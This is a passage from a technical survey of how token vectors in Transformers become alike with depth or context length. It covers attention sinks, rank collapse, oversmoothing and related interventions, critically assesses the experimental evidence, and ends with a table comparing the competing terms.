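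They also checked the rank of the value vectors, using as many tokens as a value vector has entries. The ranks in the middle layers were close to their maximum, except for some code samples with many repeated tokens in GPT-2. A linear map can't increase the rank of a matrix, so the normalised tokens that produced these vectors must have had a high rank too. The study counted singular values above a relative threshold of 0.001, which is low enough that even weak directions can pass. Together, the two measurements suggest that the tokens share a direction to some degree but are far from proportional.

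To isolate attention's effect on cosine similarity, Súkeník and colleagues compared several versions of the same step. They started with the tokens X and added the output of one head in three ways:

- each token receives only its own transformed vector, with no mixing;
- each token receives the average given by the head's learned attention weights;
- each token receives a plain average over itself and all earlier tokens.

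Each head's output was scaled up to match the size of the whole layer's output. In LLaMA3-8B, the first version lowered the mean cosine. The learned weights then raised it slightly above its starting value, and uniform weights raised it much more. The other models showed the same pattern, although the gap between learned and uniform weights was small in GPT2-XL. Trained attention therefore makes tokens more alike, but less so than plain averaging would.

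The difference depends on how evenly a head spreads its attention weights. To measure this, Súkeník and colleagues divided the entropy of each token's weights by the maximum possible entropy and averaged the result over tokens. A value of 0 means that each token puts all its weight on one token, and 1 means that attention is uniform. Cosine similarity increased noticeably more when this value was above about 0.6.

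### When mixing could separate tokens

The same paper gives conditions under which more mixing raises or lowers the mean cosine. Let Z be the normalised tokens and suppose X = βZ, so that β sets the strength of the skip connection. With U for uniform causal attention and W for the head's combined value and output matrix, the step is

Y(λ) = βZ + ((1 − λ)I + λU) Z W

At λ = 0, every token attends only to itself, and at λ = 1 attention is uniform. Let B be the covariance of a token around the mean minus the covariance between two different tokens. If expected dot products are positive, then

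the mean cosine rises with λ if β tr(BW) > 0

the mean cosine falls with λ if β tr(BW) + tr(BWWᵀ) < 0

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The result is for an approximation to the mean cosine that has the same form as the correlation used by Noci and colleagues. For individual heads, the approximation was never off by more than 0.1 at a context length of 512.

The conditions are easier to interpret when W multiplies every vector by a number w. The traces are then w and w² times the trace of B, so mixing aligns the tokens if w is positive and separates them if w is between −β and 0. With β = 1, the second range is −1 to 0, the same eigenvalue range that prevents tokens from becoming identical in the theorem of Dovonon and colleagues. The two results have different assumptions, but both depend on a head subtracting part of the average.

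This possibility seldom occurs in trained models. About half the heads met the first condition. Few heads met the second in any model except GPT2-XL, where they were still a minority. The remaining heads met neither, and the theorem makes no prediction for them. The test covers one attention step at a time and leaves out the MLPs, so it doesn't show how similarity develops over the whole network.

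### Attention sinks as a brake on mixing

If weights that separate tokens are rare, trained models need another way to limit mixing. One candidate is the attention sink, a token that receives most of a head's attention despite having little meaning. It is usually the first token, often a special marker placed at the start of every text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) argues that sinks prevent "over-mixing".

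They counted the heads that gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8, using the first 64 tokens of 170 texts:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.3% |

The share of heads that count as sinks depends heavily on the threshold. Súkeník and colleagues call a head a sink if at least 40% of its attention goes to the opening marker. They found that in 0.6% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B, tokens attend mainly to themselves, and that these heads make up more than a tenth of those that aren't sinks. More than 94% of heads are therefore sinks by their definition. The two studies also used different texts, which may explain part of the difference.

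Barbero and colleagues explain the effect on mixing with an upper bound on how strongly the final vector of token j responds to a small change in the input vector of token i:

‖∂v_j^(L) / ∂v_i^(0)‖ ≤ C^L × sum over paths from i to j of the product of their weights

A path visits one token per layer. Its weight at each step is the attention along that step, summed over all heads, plus 1 for the skip connection if the path stays at the same token. (The printed theorem adds 1/H for H heads, but its proof gives 1.) The constant C covers the other components, and the bound treats the attention weights as fixed.

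A head that gives the first token a weight of 0.8 leaves a total of 0.2 for the others. Information that passes between different later tokens through three such heads in succession is therefore weighted by at most 0.2³ = 0.008. The first token can't relay this information, because a causal mask prevents its vector from depending on later tokens.

However, reducing this sensitivity doesn't by itself keep tokens distinct. In an attention-only network, if all tokens attended only to the first one, they would become identical after one layer. A sink keeps tokens apart only if a skip connection preserves them and the sink's value vector is short, so that the head adds almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues found such a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. It attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and to the opening marker otherwise. In their example, the marker's value vector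 was the shortest and the apostrophe's was the longest.

The geometry of the tokens makes sinks easy to produce. Súkeník and colleagues prove that a group of tokens can all give the first token their highest attention score only if the group lies on one side of a plane through the origin. For example, two opposite tokens can't both have a positive score with the same key. The differences between the first token and each of the others must also lie on one side of some such plane. Both conditions hold if the first token has no positive cosine with any other token, which was true in all the middle layers of GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 7B. The other tokens therefore lie on the opposite side from the first, and this alignment helps the heads switch off.

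### What happens without the opening marker

Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and tracked the effect through the layers of Gemma 7B. When they left out the beginning-of-sequence token, the change affected the other tokens much more and the attention maps became smoother. This supports the claim that the attention sink limits mixing, but the experiment measured how sensitive tokens are to each other, not how similar they are. For example, a network that swapped two tokens would make each one depend entirely on the other without making them any more alike.

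In a second test, the researchers measured similarity directly. They asked Gemma to add increasingly long lists of numbers and computed the Frobenius residual at the last layer. The residual was larger with the marker, and the gap widened as the lists grew. But they didn't divide the residual by the size of the token matrix. If tokens keep a fixed average distance from their mean, the residual of n tokens grows in proportion to √n, so the gap between two such residuals would widen even if neither set of tokens was converging. A few tokens with large norms could also account for some of the difference.

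Training small models gives a clearer view of whether sinks are useful. Barbero and colleagues trained language models with about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, with different rules for the opening marker. Here a head counts as a sink if it gives the first token an average weight of at least 0.3:

| Training | Marker present in the test | Heads with a sink | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
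| Marker always first | yes | 90.8% | 2.69 |
| Marker always first | no | 0.05% | 7.56 |
| No opening marker | no | 65.2% | 2.70 |
| Attention within documents, with markers | yes | 83.3% | 2.67 |
| Attention within documents, with markers | no | 50.2% | 2.68 |
| Attention within documents, no opening marker | no | 28.2% | 2.67 |

Removing the marker from the first model eliminates the sinks and nearly triples the loss, but this model was never trained on text without the marker, so the test also gives it unfamiliar input. The fourth and fifth rows come from a single model that could sometimes attend to documents without relying on a fixed first marker. Removing the marker from that model cut the share of sinks by 33 percentage points but raised the loss by only 0.01. Across the models tested under their normal conditions, the share ranged from 28% to 91%, while the loss barely differed.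 Sinks form readily, but these results don't show that a model needs many of them to predict well.

In another set of models, each trained on 5 billion tokens, sinks were almost absent with contexts of 128 tokens and far more common with longer ones, while the losses were again comparable. This trend and the trend with size in the Llama models are consistent with the idea that longer contexts need more protection from mixing, but neither experiment measured whether the tokens would have become more alike without the sinks.

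### Heads that attend to their own token

A head can also avoid mixing by giving each token its own transformed vector, which Súkeník and colleagues call diagonal attention. They found that 6% of heads in GPT-2 Medium, 9.5% in Gemma 7B and 0.6% in Llama 3.1 8B placed at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal. Unlike a sink with a small value vector, such a head still changes the tokens. It works like an additional MLP, except that its map is linear.

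They attribute the greater number of sinks to the penalty that training places on large weights. For T + 1 tokens at right angles to one another, including the opening marker, the combined query-key matrix needs one large singular value, of size κ√(T + 1), to make every token attend to the marker, where κ sets how sharply attention concentrates. It needs T + 1 singular values of size κ to make each token attend to itself (diagonal attention). The penalty is proportional to the sum of the singular values, which for 1,024 tokens is 32κ for the sink and 1,024κ for diagonal attention.

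The comparison can change if the update to each token is useful, because a model with a sink must make that update in the MLP instead. Súkeník and colleagues prove that the sink still has the lower cost under certain conditions, including in a version of a copying task with long contexts. When they trained single blocks on this task, the cost of the diagonal solution grew almost in proportion to context length beyond 100 tokens, while that of the sink barely grew.

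### Language models used for retrieval

Late-layer similarity between tokens could matter most when a language model must represent a whole text as one vector, as in retrieval, where a system compares a question's vector with those of documents to find relevant evidence. Ko and colleagues report high "token covariance" and low effective rank in the deep layers of Gemma 2. Models trained to use the same weights for retrieval and text generation had higher covariance and lower effective rank than the original Gemma 2.

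As explained earlier, these two measures can't distinguish a large shared mean from the loss of differences between tokens, so the result is evidence that tokens are aligned, not that they are proportional or identical. Ko and colleagues argue that concentrated tokens blur the distinction between relevant evidence and distractors. But their retriever averages the tokens of each text before comparing texts, so even if all the tokens in each document were identical, the averages could still differ between documents. Retrieval suffers if documents become alike or if tokens lose details that the average should contain, and similarity within one document doesn't show that either has happened.

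ShiftRAG improved retrieval and question answering. It penalises squared cosines between tokens in the last layers to keep tokens apart. It also trains the retriever with a new relevance score based on differences between layers, and passes information from the retriever to the generator through learned vectors. The overall improvement therefore doesn't measure the benefit of keeping tokens apart on its own.

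### Does alignment limit depth?

Dovonon and colleagues note that Transformer performance can quickly stop improving as layers are added, and that tokens grow more similar over the same range. This correlation is some evidence that token similarity harms performance, but greater depth could cause both independently. The 48-layer post-norm model described at the start gives stronger evidence of harm, because its runs with collapsed tokens learned little more than word frequencies. However, those were failed training runs, and the moderate alignment of tokens in working models may have no such effect.

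Interventions can go further. Masumura and Taki replaced ordinary attention with their version that carries scores from layer to layer. The peaks near 1 in the cosine plots disappeared, and performance usually improved:

| Model and task | Ordinary attention | Modified attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 22.87 | 20.70 |
| GPT-2 Medium, WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 20.85 | 19.61 |
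| ViT-Tiny, CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 73.1% | 72.0% |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| ViT-Large, CIFAR-100 (accuracy) | 72.9% | 75.8% |
| ViT-Base, ImageNet (accuracy) | 76.1% | 76.4% |

Lower perplexity means better prediction. The modified models in the table all set both the memory of past scores and the weight of the skip connection to 0.5.

The CIFAR-100 results fit the idea that token alignment limits useful depth. Accuracy was 2.5 percentage points lower with ViT-Large than with ViT-Base for the ordinary model, but only 0.4 points lower for the modified one. However, ViT-Large is also wider, and a large model can overfit a small dataset for reasons unrelated to token similarity. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ViT-Large did slightly better than the ordinary ViT-Base.

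Besides changing token similarity, the modification carries attention scores forward and reweights the skip connection, and both parts affected accuracy. In ViT-Tiny on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 72.1% with both parts, 71.2% without the memory of past scores and 69.9% without the skip connection. The ordinary model did better than any of these. Transfer to new image collections also gave mixed results, with accuracy rising from 51.5% to 87.5% on cars but falling from 95.0% to 83.6% on dogs. These experiments show that a design with less similar tokens can perform better, but not that the lower similarity is the reason.

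The intervention by Yan and colleagues is more direct because it leaves the trained layers unchanged. Their method, SoftDecay, takes the token matrix at the last layer, enlarges its smaller singular values relative to the largest, and rebuilds the matrix. It applies the function

f(σ) = −ln(1 − α(σ + α)) / α

to each singular value σ and then rescales the results so that the largest keeps its original value. With α = −0.6, singular values of 100, 10 and 1 become 100, 46 and 5.2.

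Without further training, this raised BERT's average score on seven tests of sentence similarity from 62.97 to 71.26, measured as rank correlation with human judgements multiplied by 100. The result suggests that the weaker directions still held useful information, which had too little weight in the original vectors. Whitening, which makes the vectors vary equally in all directions, removed almost all similarity between them but scored only 67.77. Reducing similarity further therefore did not always improve the score, probably because whitening also changed which vectors were near neighbours.

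These tests compare sentences, so they are better evidence about vectors from different texts than about tokens in one sequence. Yan and colleagues attribute DistilBERT's smaller gain to its having only six layers, which should make token uniformity less severe. But on one of the test sets, they measured a mean cosine, apparently between sentence vectors, of 0.73 for DistilBERT, 0.70 for ALBERT and 0.62 for BERT. These values don't support an explanation based on depth. When they trained the models further on classification tasks, SoftDecay raised BERT's accuracy on one small inference dataset from 65.0% to 68.2%, but slightly lowered ALBERT's accuracy on sentiment and paraphrase tasks.

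### When smoothing helps

Averaging can remove noise as well as useful differences. Zhang and Papyan take this view from a 2023 analysis of graph neural networks by Wu, Chen and colleagues. Suppose each token has a signal s, which identifies its class, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging four tokens of one class keeps the signal and halves the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio doubles. If one of the four belongs to a class with signal −s, the average signal is s/2 and the ratio is the same as before averaging. With two tokens from each class, the signal cancels.

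Zhang and Papyan tested whether models benefit from more control over averaging. They replaced some attention heads with "Laplacian heads", which use I − P in place of P:

X becomes X + (I − P) LN(X) W

A Laplacian head computes the difference between each token and the average an ordinary head would compute for it, so its output is zero when all normalised tokens are the same. The sign of the learned matrix W determines whether the head pulls tokens towards their averages or pushes them away.

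If we ignore normalisation in the earlier example with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, a Laplacian head whose W reverses every vector halves the difference between the two tokens and leaves their mean unchanged. An ordinary head whose W leaves vectors unchanged multiplies the difference by 1.5 and the mean by 2. Relative to the mean, the difference therefore falls to 0.5 of its original value with the Laplacian head and 0.75 with the ordinary one. If the Laplacian head's W had the opposite sign, the head would enlarge the difference by half.

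The trained models used the new heads mainly for smoothing, and performed better:

| Task | No Laplacian heads | Best result | All heads Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ViT-B (accuracy) | 75.1% | 77.0% with 12 of 12 | 77.0% |
| ImageNet, ViT-B (accuracy) | 81.5% | 82.7% with 3 of 12 | 82.3% |
| ImageNet, self-supervised ViT-S (accuracy) | 72.1% | 73.3% with 3 of 6 | 72.9% |
| Image segmentation, the same ViT-S (overlap score) | 30.3 | 32.1 with 3 of 6 | 30.0 |
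| Language model, 1.45 billion parameters (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.679 with 15 of 15 | 0.679 |

In the ImageNet classifiers with more Laplacian heads, the mean cosine similarity between tokens rose more steeply with depth. At the last layer, less of the total variance came from differences between tokens of the same image, and more came from differences between classes. The tokens were more aligned and closer to their image's mean, but not identical.

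The language model showed a different kind of smoothing. After Zhang and Papyan subtracted each sequence's mean token, fewer directions accounted for 99% of the variance, though the tokens didn't necessarily point the same way or lie close together. Tokens with the same next word also formed more distinct groups, which is useful for prediction.

The experiments contradict the claim that more similar tokens always make a model worse, but they don't prove that smoothing caused the improvement, because Laplacian heads also change what the network can compute. The most smoothing wasn't always best. On ImageNet, three Laplacian heads per layer gave higher accuracy than twelve. In segmentation, where the model must label each part of an image separately, replacing every head removed the gain.

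## What the different names refer to

The term "over-smoothing" implies that some smoothing is useful. Li, Han and Wu (2018) used it in this sense in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, for graph networks that average each node's vector with those of its neighbours. On Cora, a dataset of scientific papers linked by citations, one layer classified 70.8% of papers correctly with this averaging and 53.1% without it. With two layers, the figures were 79.8% and 55.9%. Papers tend to cite others on the same subject, so averaging brings the vectors of papers in the same class closer together.

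Too much averaging also mixes the classes. Li and his co-authors ran untrained networks of one to five layers on the friendship graph of a karate club, whose 34 members belong to two classes. Two layers separated the classes fairly well, but three or more mixed them. They also prove that repeated averaging, without learned weights, makes all vectors equal within a connected component, which is a part of the graph where a chain of links joins every pair of nodes. A graph with three components can therefore keep three different vectors.

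With the symmetric weights that these networks normally use, the vectors instead become proportional to one another, each scaled by the square root of its node's number of neighbours. (The printed theorem has the inverse square root, but the paper's text and a direct calculation give the square root.) So the name covered both identical and proportional vectors from the start.

### Rank collapse before Transformers

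A year before Dong and colleagues published their theorem on attention, Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2020) used the term "rank collapse" for MLPs with random initial weights, in *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks*. The vectors that become alike in these MLPs belong to separate inputs, such as different photographs, which the network processes in the same batch.

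These MLPs collapse because each layer multiplies all the vectors by that layer's weight matrix, and a product of many random matrices stretches one direction far more than the rest. No layer averages one input with another. Suppose each layer keeps the first feature and halves the second. After ten layers, the vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (2, 1) become about (1, 0.001), (−1, 0.001) and (2, 0.001). They are almost proportional, but their lengths and signs still differ.

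When each row of X is a token vector, an attention matrix multiplies X from the left and a weight matrix multiplies it from the right. Repeated averaging by attention makes the rows equal, while repeated multiplication by weight matrices makes them proportional. Both limits have rank one, so the term "rank collapse" fits both.

Daneshmand and colleagues also tested whether low rank harms training. On small images of clothing, MLPs without normalisation learned almost nothing with more than 10 layers. Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature using its values across the batch, kept the rank high and preserved most of the accuracy up to 32 layers. When the researchers raised the rank of deep unnormalised networks before training, the networks could learn. This result is better evidence of a causal effect than the correlation with depth, although it concerns differences between inputs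 rather than between tokens.

Aurelien Lucchi, a co-author of that paper, also worked on *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, which studied rank collapse among tokens two years later.

### From token uniformity to token similarity

Dong and colleagues wrote that self-attention has an inductive bias, or built-in tendency, towards "token uniformity", and they called the loss of rank with depth "rank collapse". In their theorem, both names refer to the same limit, a matrix with identical rows. They distinguished their result, which concerns the output of the whole network, from earlier studies of the rank of individual attention matrices.

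Yu and Zhang (2023), in *Why "Classic" Transformers Are Shallow and How to Make Them Go Deep*, list token uniformity, rank collapse, representation degeneration and representation anisotropy as names for one phenomenon. They chose the name "token similarity" for their own measure to avoid confusion with existing ones. Token similarity equals 1 − (relative residual)², and Wang, Han and colleagues later used the same measure under the same name. Yu and Zhang prefer a continuous measure to the rank itself because a matrix with a token similarity of 0.99 can still have full rank.

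In tests on 100-layer versions of BERT and ALBERT with random initial weights, token similarity and mean cosine similarity both rose to one in almost the same pattern. According to the paper's theory, 1 − token similarity eventually halves with each layer. Over twenty layers it then shrinks by a factor of about a million, but the relative residual shrinks by a factor of only about a thousand, because token similarity uses squares.

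The gradients in each layer of BERT stayed roughly the same size overall, so Yu and Zhang argue that token similarity, not vanishing gradients, is the root cause of the problems in deep models. But gradients within a layer can change even when their overall size is steady. As tokens align, the gradients for queries and keys shrink while those for values grow.

The two remaining names on Yan and colleagues' list, "representation degeneration" and "anisotropy", come from work on word vectors across a whole vocabulary or collection of texts. They trace "representation degeneration" to studies that attributed the problem to the frequencies of rare words. Anisotropy means that vectors spread unevenly across directions. Neither name implies that the tokens of one sequence become more alike with depth.

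### Synonyms or separate effects?

Several papers treat the main names as synonyms. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rank collapse is also known as oversmoothing or token uniformity. Masumura and Taki use all three names in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* to describe how image patches become more similar with depth. Lee calls rank collapse another name for over-smoothing.

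Yan and colleagues disagree, concluding from the full-rank BERT results described earlier that preventing rank collapse does not necessarily prevent token uniformity. They use "rank collapse" to mean an actual loss of rank and "token uniformity" to mean that tokens share much of their information, which they measure by cosine similarity.

This result is compatible with the footnote by Wu and colleagues, who measure rank collapse by the residual, because a residual can shrink without any loss of rank. The disagreement is largely about whether "rank collapse" refers to the rank or to the distance from identical tokens.

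Barbero and colleagues call a matrix collapsed when its residual is below a chosen threshold Δ. In a footnote, they acknowledge that the matrix can still have full rank for any positive Δ, so "rank collapse" may not be the best name, but they keep it for consistency with earlier papers.

Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) separate the names differently in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*. They use "oversmoothing" for tokens that become indistinguishable and "rank collapse" for tokens confined to a low-dimensional subspace (a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin). Identical tokens satisfy both definitions, while tokens spread over a plane in a 768-dimensional space satisfy only the second.

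The distinction suits their own result, in which the tokens move towards two opposite points on a sphere. This happens from almost all starting positions under certain assumptions about the weights, which they say trained models are unlikely to meet exactly. Their model has causal attention, a skip connection and normalisation but no MLP, and it treats depth as continuous time. The tokens also gathered at two opposite points in a simulation with 64 tokens, two features and 5,000 layers that shared the same random weights.

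If 32 tokens end at each of the two points, the matrix has rank one, but the mean cosine similarity between tokens is −1/63 and the relative residual is 1. Under Nguyen and colleagues' definitions, this is rank collapse without complete oversmoothing, because each token is still easy to distinguish from the 32 at the other point. A researcher who treated the names as synonyms and measured only the residual would report no collapse.

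Their review of earlier work distinguishes the two names less clearly. It lists Dong and colleagues' theorem only under rank collapse, although the tokens in that theorem become identical and therefore also oversmooth. It also places a study of entropy collapse, which concerns attention weights, under rank collapse.

Roth and Dovonon and colleagues draw the line elsewhere again, as described earlier, and make oversmoothing and rank collapse overlapping categories.

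### Representational collapse in long contexts

The effects described so far develop as a network gets deeper, but tokens can also become alike at a fixed depth as the text gets longer. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024), an earlier paper by Barbero and other co-authors, examines language models' failures at simple copying and counting and attributes them to information missing from the last token's vector, which the model uses to predict the next token. The paper calls one form of this loss "representational collapse".

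Barbero and colleagues define the term for a text that ends with the same token twice. As the text before these two tokens grows, their vectors at the last layer, v_(n−1) and v_n, may move closer together. Representational collapse means that

‖v_n − v_(n−1)‖ < Δ

Under a causal mask, the first copy's vector can't depend on the second copy, so it is the same vector the model would use to predict the next token if the text ended there. If the two copies' vectors are nearly equal, the model can hardly distinguish a text that ends with one copy from a text that ends with two, which would make counting difficult.

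Lee instead describes representational collapse for two texts that differ only in their last tokens. This difference is harder to erase because a skip connection carries it forward however long the text is.

Barbero and colleagues prove that rank collapse implies representational collapse. Suppose the Frobenius norm of the residual R is less than Δ/2. Each token's distance from the mean token m is at most ‖R‖_F, so the triangle inequality gives

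‖v_n − v_(n−1)‖ ≤ ‖v_n − m‖ + ‖v_(n−1) − m‖ ≤ 2‖R‖_F < Δ

The factor of 2 could be lowered to √2, because the squares of the two distances add up to at most ‖R‖_F². The tokens (2, 1) and (2, −1) reach this limit, with a residual norm of √2 and a distance of 2 between them.

The converse fails because representational collapse constrains only two tokens. For example, suppose a text has n tokens with one feature each, all 0 except the last two, which are 1. After one layer of uniform causal attention with a skip connection and an identity value matrix, the earlier tokens stay at 0, while the last two become 1 + 1/(n − 1) and 1 + 2/n.

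| Tokens in the text | Distance between the last two | Frobenius norm of the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 1.46 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 1.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.0010 | 1.41 |

The last two tokens become almost equal, but they remain far from the others, so the residual hardly changes.

Barbero and colleagues add that rank collapse occurs only in linear systems. The 48-layer model described at the start is a counterexample, because it had nonlinear MLPs and its tokens still became nearly identical in the failed training runs.

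Lee also uses "representation collapse" as another name for over-squashing, but *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* treats the two as separate phenomena. Over-squashing occurs when a fixed-size vector has to hold information from more and more inputs and becomes insensitive to some of them. It is measured by how sensitive one token's final vector is to another token's input. In the example above, increasing the first token by 0.1 changes the last by only 0.1/n.

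Low sensitivity doesn't necessarily make tokens alike, since the attention sinks described earlier can reduce it while skip connections keep the tokens distinct.

### Rank collapse in width

In *Mind the Gap*, Naderi, Nait Saada and Tanner use "rank collapse in depth" for tokens that converge over many layers and "rank collapse in width" for a loss of rank in the attention matrix as the context grows. The second name is easy to misread because a network's width usually means the number of features per token.

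They attribute the effect to a gap between the two largest singular values of the attention matrix at initialisation. Suppose there are n tokens and each attention weight is 1/n plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1/(2n). The errors are independent except that each row must still sum to one. The uniform part of the matrix then has a singular value of 1, while the largest singular value of the errors is about 1/√n, by random matrix theory. This is 0.1 for 100 tokens and 0.01 for 10,000.

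The matrix is therefore closer to a plain average when the context is longer. If there is no skip connection and the value matrix leaves vectors unchanged, one layer reduces the residual to at most about a tenth of its size for 100 tokens and a hundredth for 10,000. Rank collapse in width thus speeds up rank collapse in depth. The paper's remedy is to remove the exceptionally large component, much as Wang, Han and colleagues subtracted the average from their attention matrices.

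Training can make attention less uniform, but Barbero and colleagues cite a proof by Veličković and colleagues (2024) that attention can't stay concentrated as contexts grow indefinitely, because its scores have a limited range. For example, if the scores in a row of n tokens never differ by more than 5, no weight can exceed e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1), which is 0.60 for 100 tokens and 0.015 for 10,000.

### Attention collapse and entropy collapse

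"Attention collapse" refers to attention maps becoming similar from layer to layer, which DeepViT reported in image models in 2021. Identical tokens produce identical maps when there is no mask, but maps can also be identical when the tokens differ.

"Entropy collapse" refers to attention that concentrates on very few tokens. Its measure is the entropy of a token's attention weights, −Σ p log p. For 128 tokens, the maximum entropy is 4.85, which occurs when the weights are uniform. If one token receives 97% of the weight and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is 0.28. Yu and Zhang cite a study that linked entropy collapse to unstable gradients during training.

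In unmasked attention, identical tokens always produce uniform attention weights, so attention entropy is at its maximum when rank collapse is complete. Low attention entropy can keep tokens distinct, if each token attends to itself, or make them identical, if all tokens in an attention-only network attend to the first one.

The entropy of the singular values, which appeared earlier as a measure of rank, is a different quantity.

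Two other names refer to problems outside this subject. In self-supervised learning, "representation collapse" means that a model gives different inputs nearly the same vector. "Model collapse" means that models lose quality or variety when they train on the output of earlier models.

### The names compared

The last column of this table gives the condition of the tokens when each effect is complete.

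| Name | What becomes alike | What grows | Usual measure | Condition of the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversmoothing, in graph networks | Node vectors in a connected component | Depth | Energy of the differences between neighbours | Identical, or proportional to the square root of the number of neighbours |
| Oversmoothing, in Transformers | Tokens | Depth | High-to-low frequency ratio or mean cosine similarity | Identical by the first measure, proportional with one sign by the second |
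| Token uniformity | Tokens | Depth | Residual or mean cosine similarity | Identical by the first measure, proportional with one sign by the second |
| Token similarity | Tokens | Depth | 1 − (relative residual)² | Identical |
| Rank collapse, in theorems about attention | Tokens | Depth | Residual | Identical |
| Rank collapse, as a loss of dimensions | Directions of the tokens | Depth | Exact or effective rank | Confined to a subspace; proportional if the rank is one |
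| Rank collapse, in MLPs | Vectors of separate inputs | Depth | Number of singular values above a threshold | None for tokens; the inputs' vectors become proportional |
| Rank collapse in width | Rows of the attention matrix | Context | Gap between the two largest singular values | Nearly identical after one layer without a skip connection |
| Representational collapse | The last two tokens, when the text repeats its final token | Context | Distance between the two vectors | Those two identical, the rest unrestricted |
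| Attention collapse | Attention maps of different layers | Depth | Similarity between maps | None |
| Entropy collapse | Nothing; each token's attention concentrates | Training | Entropy of the attention weights | None |
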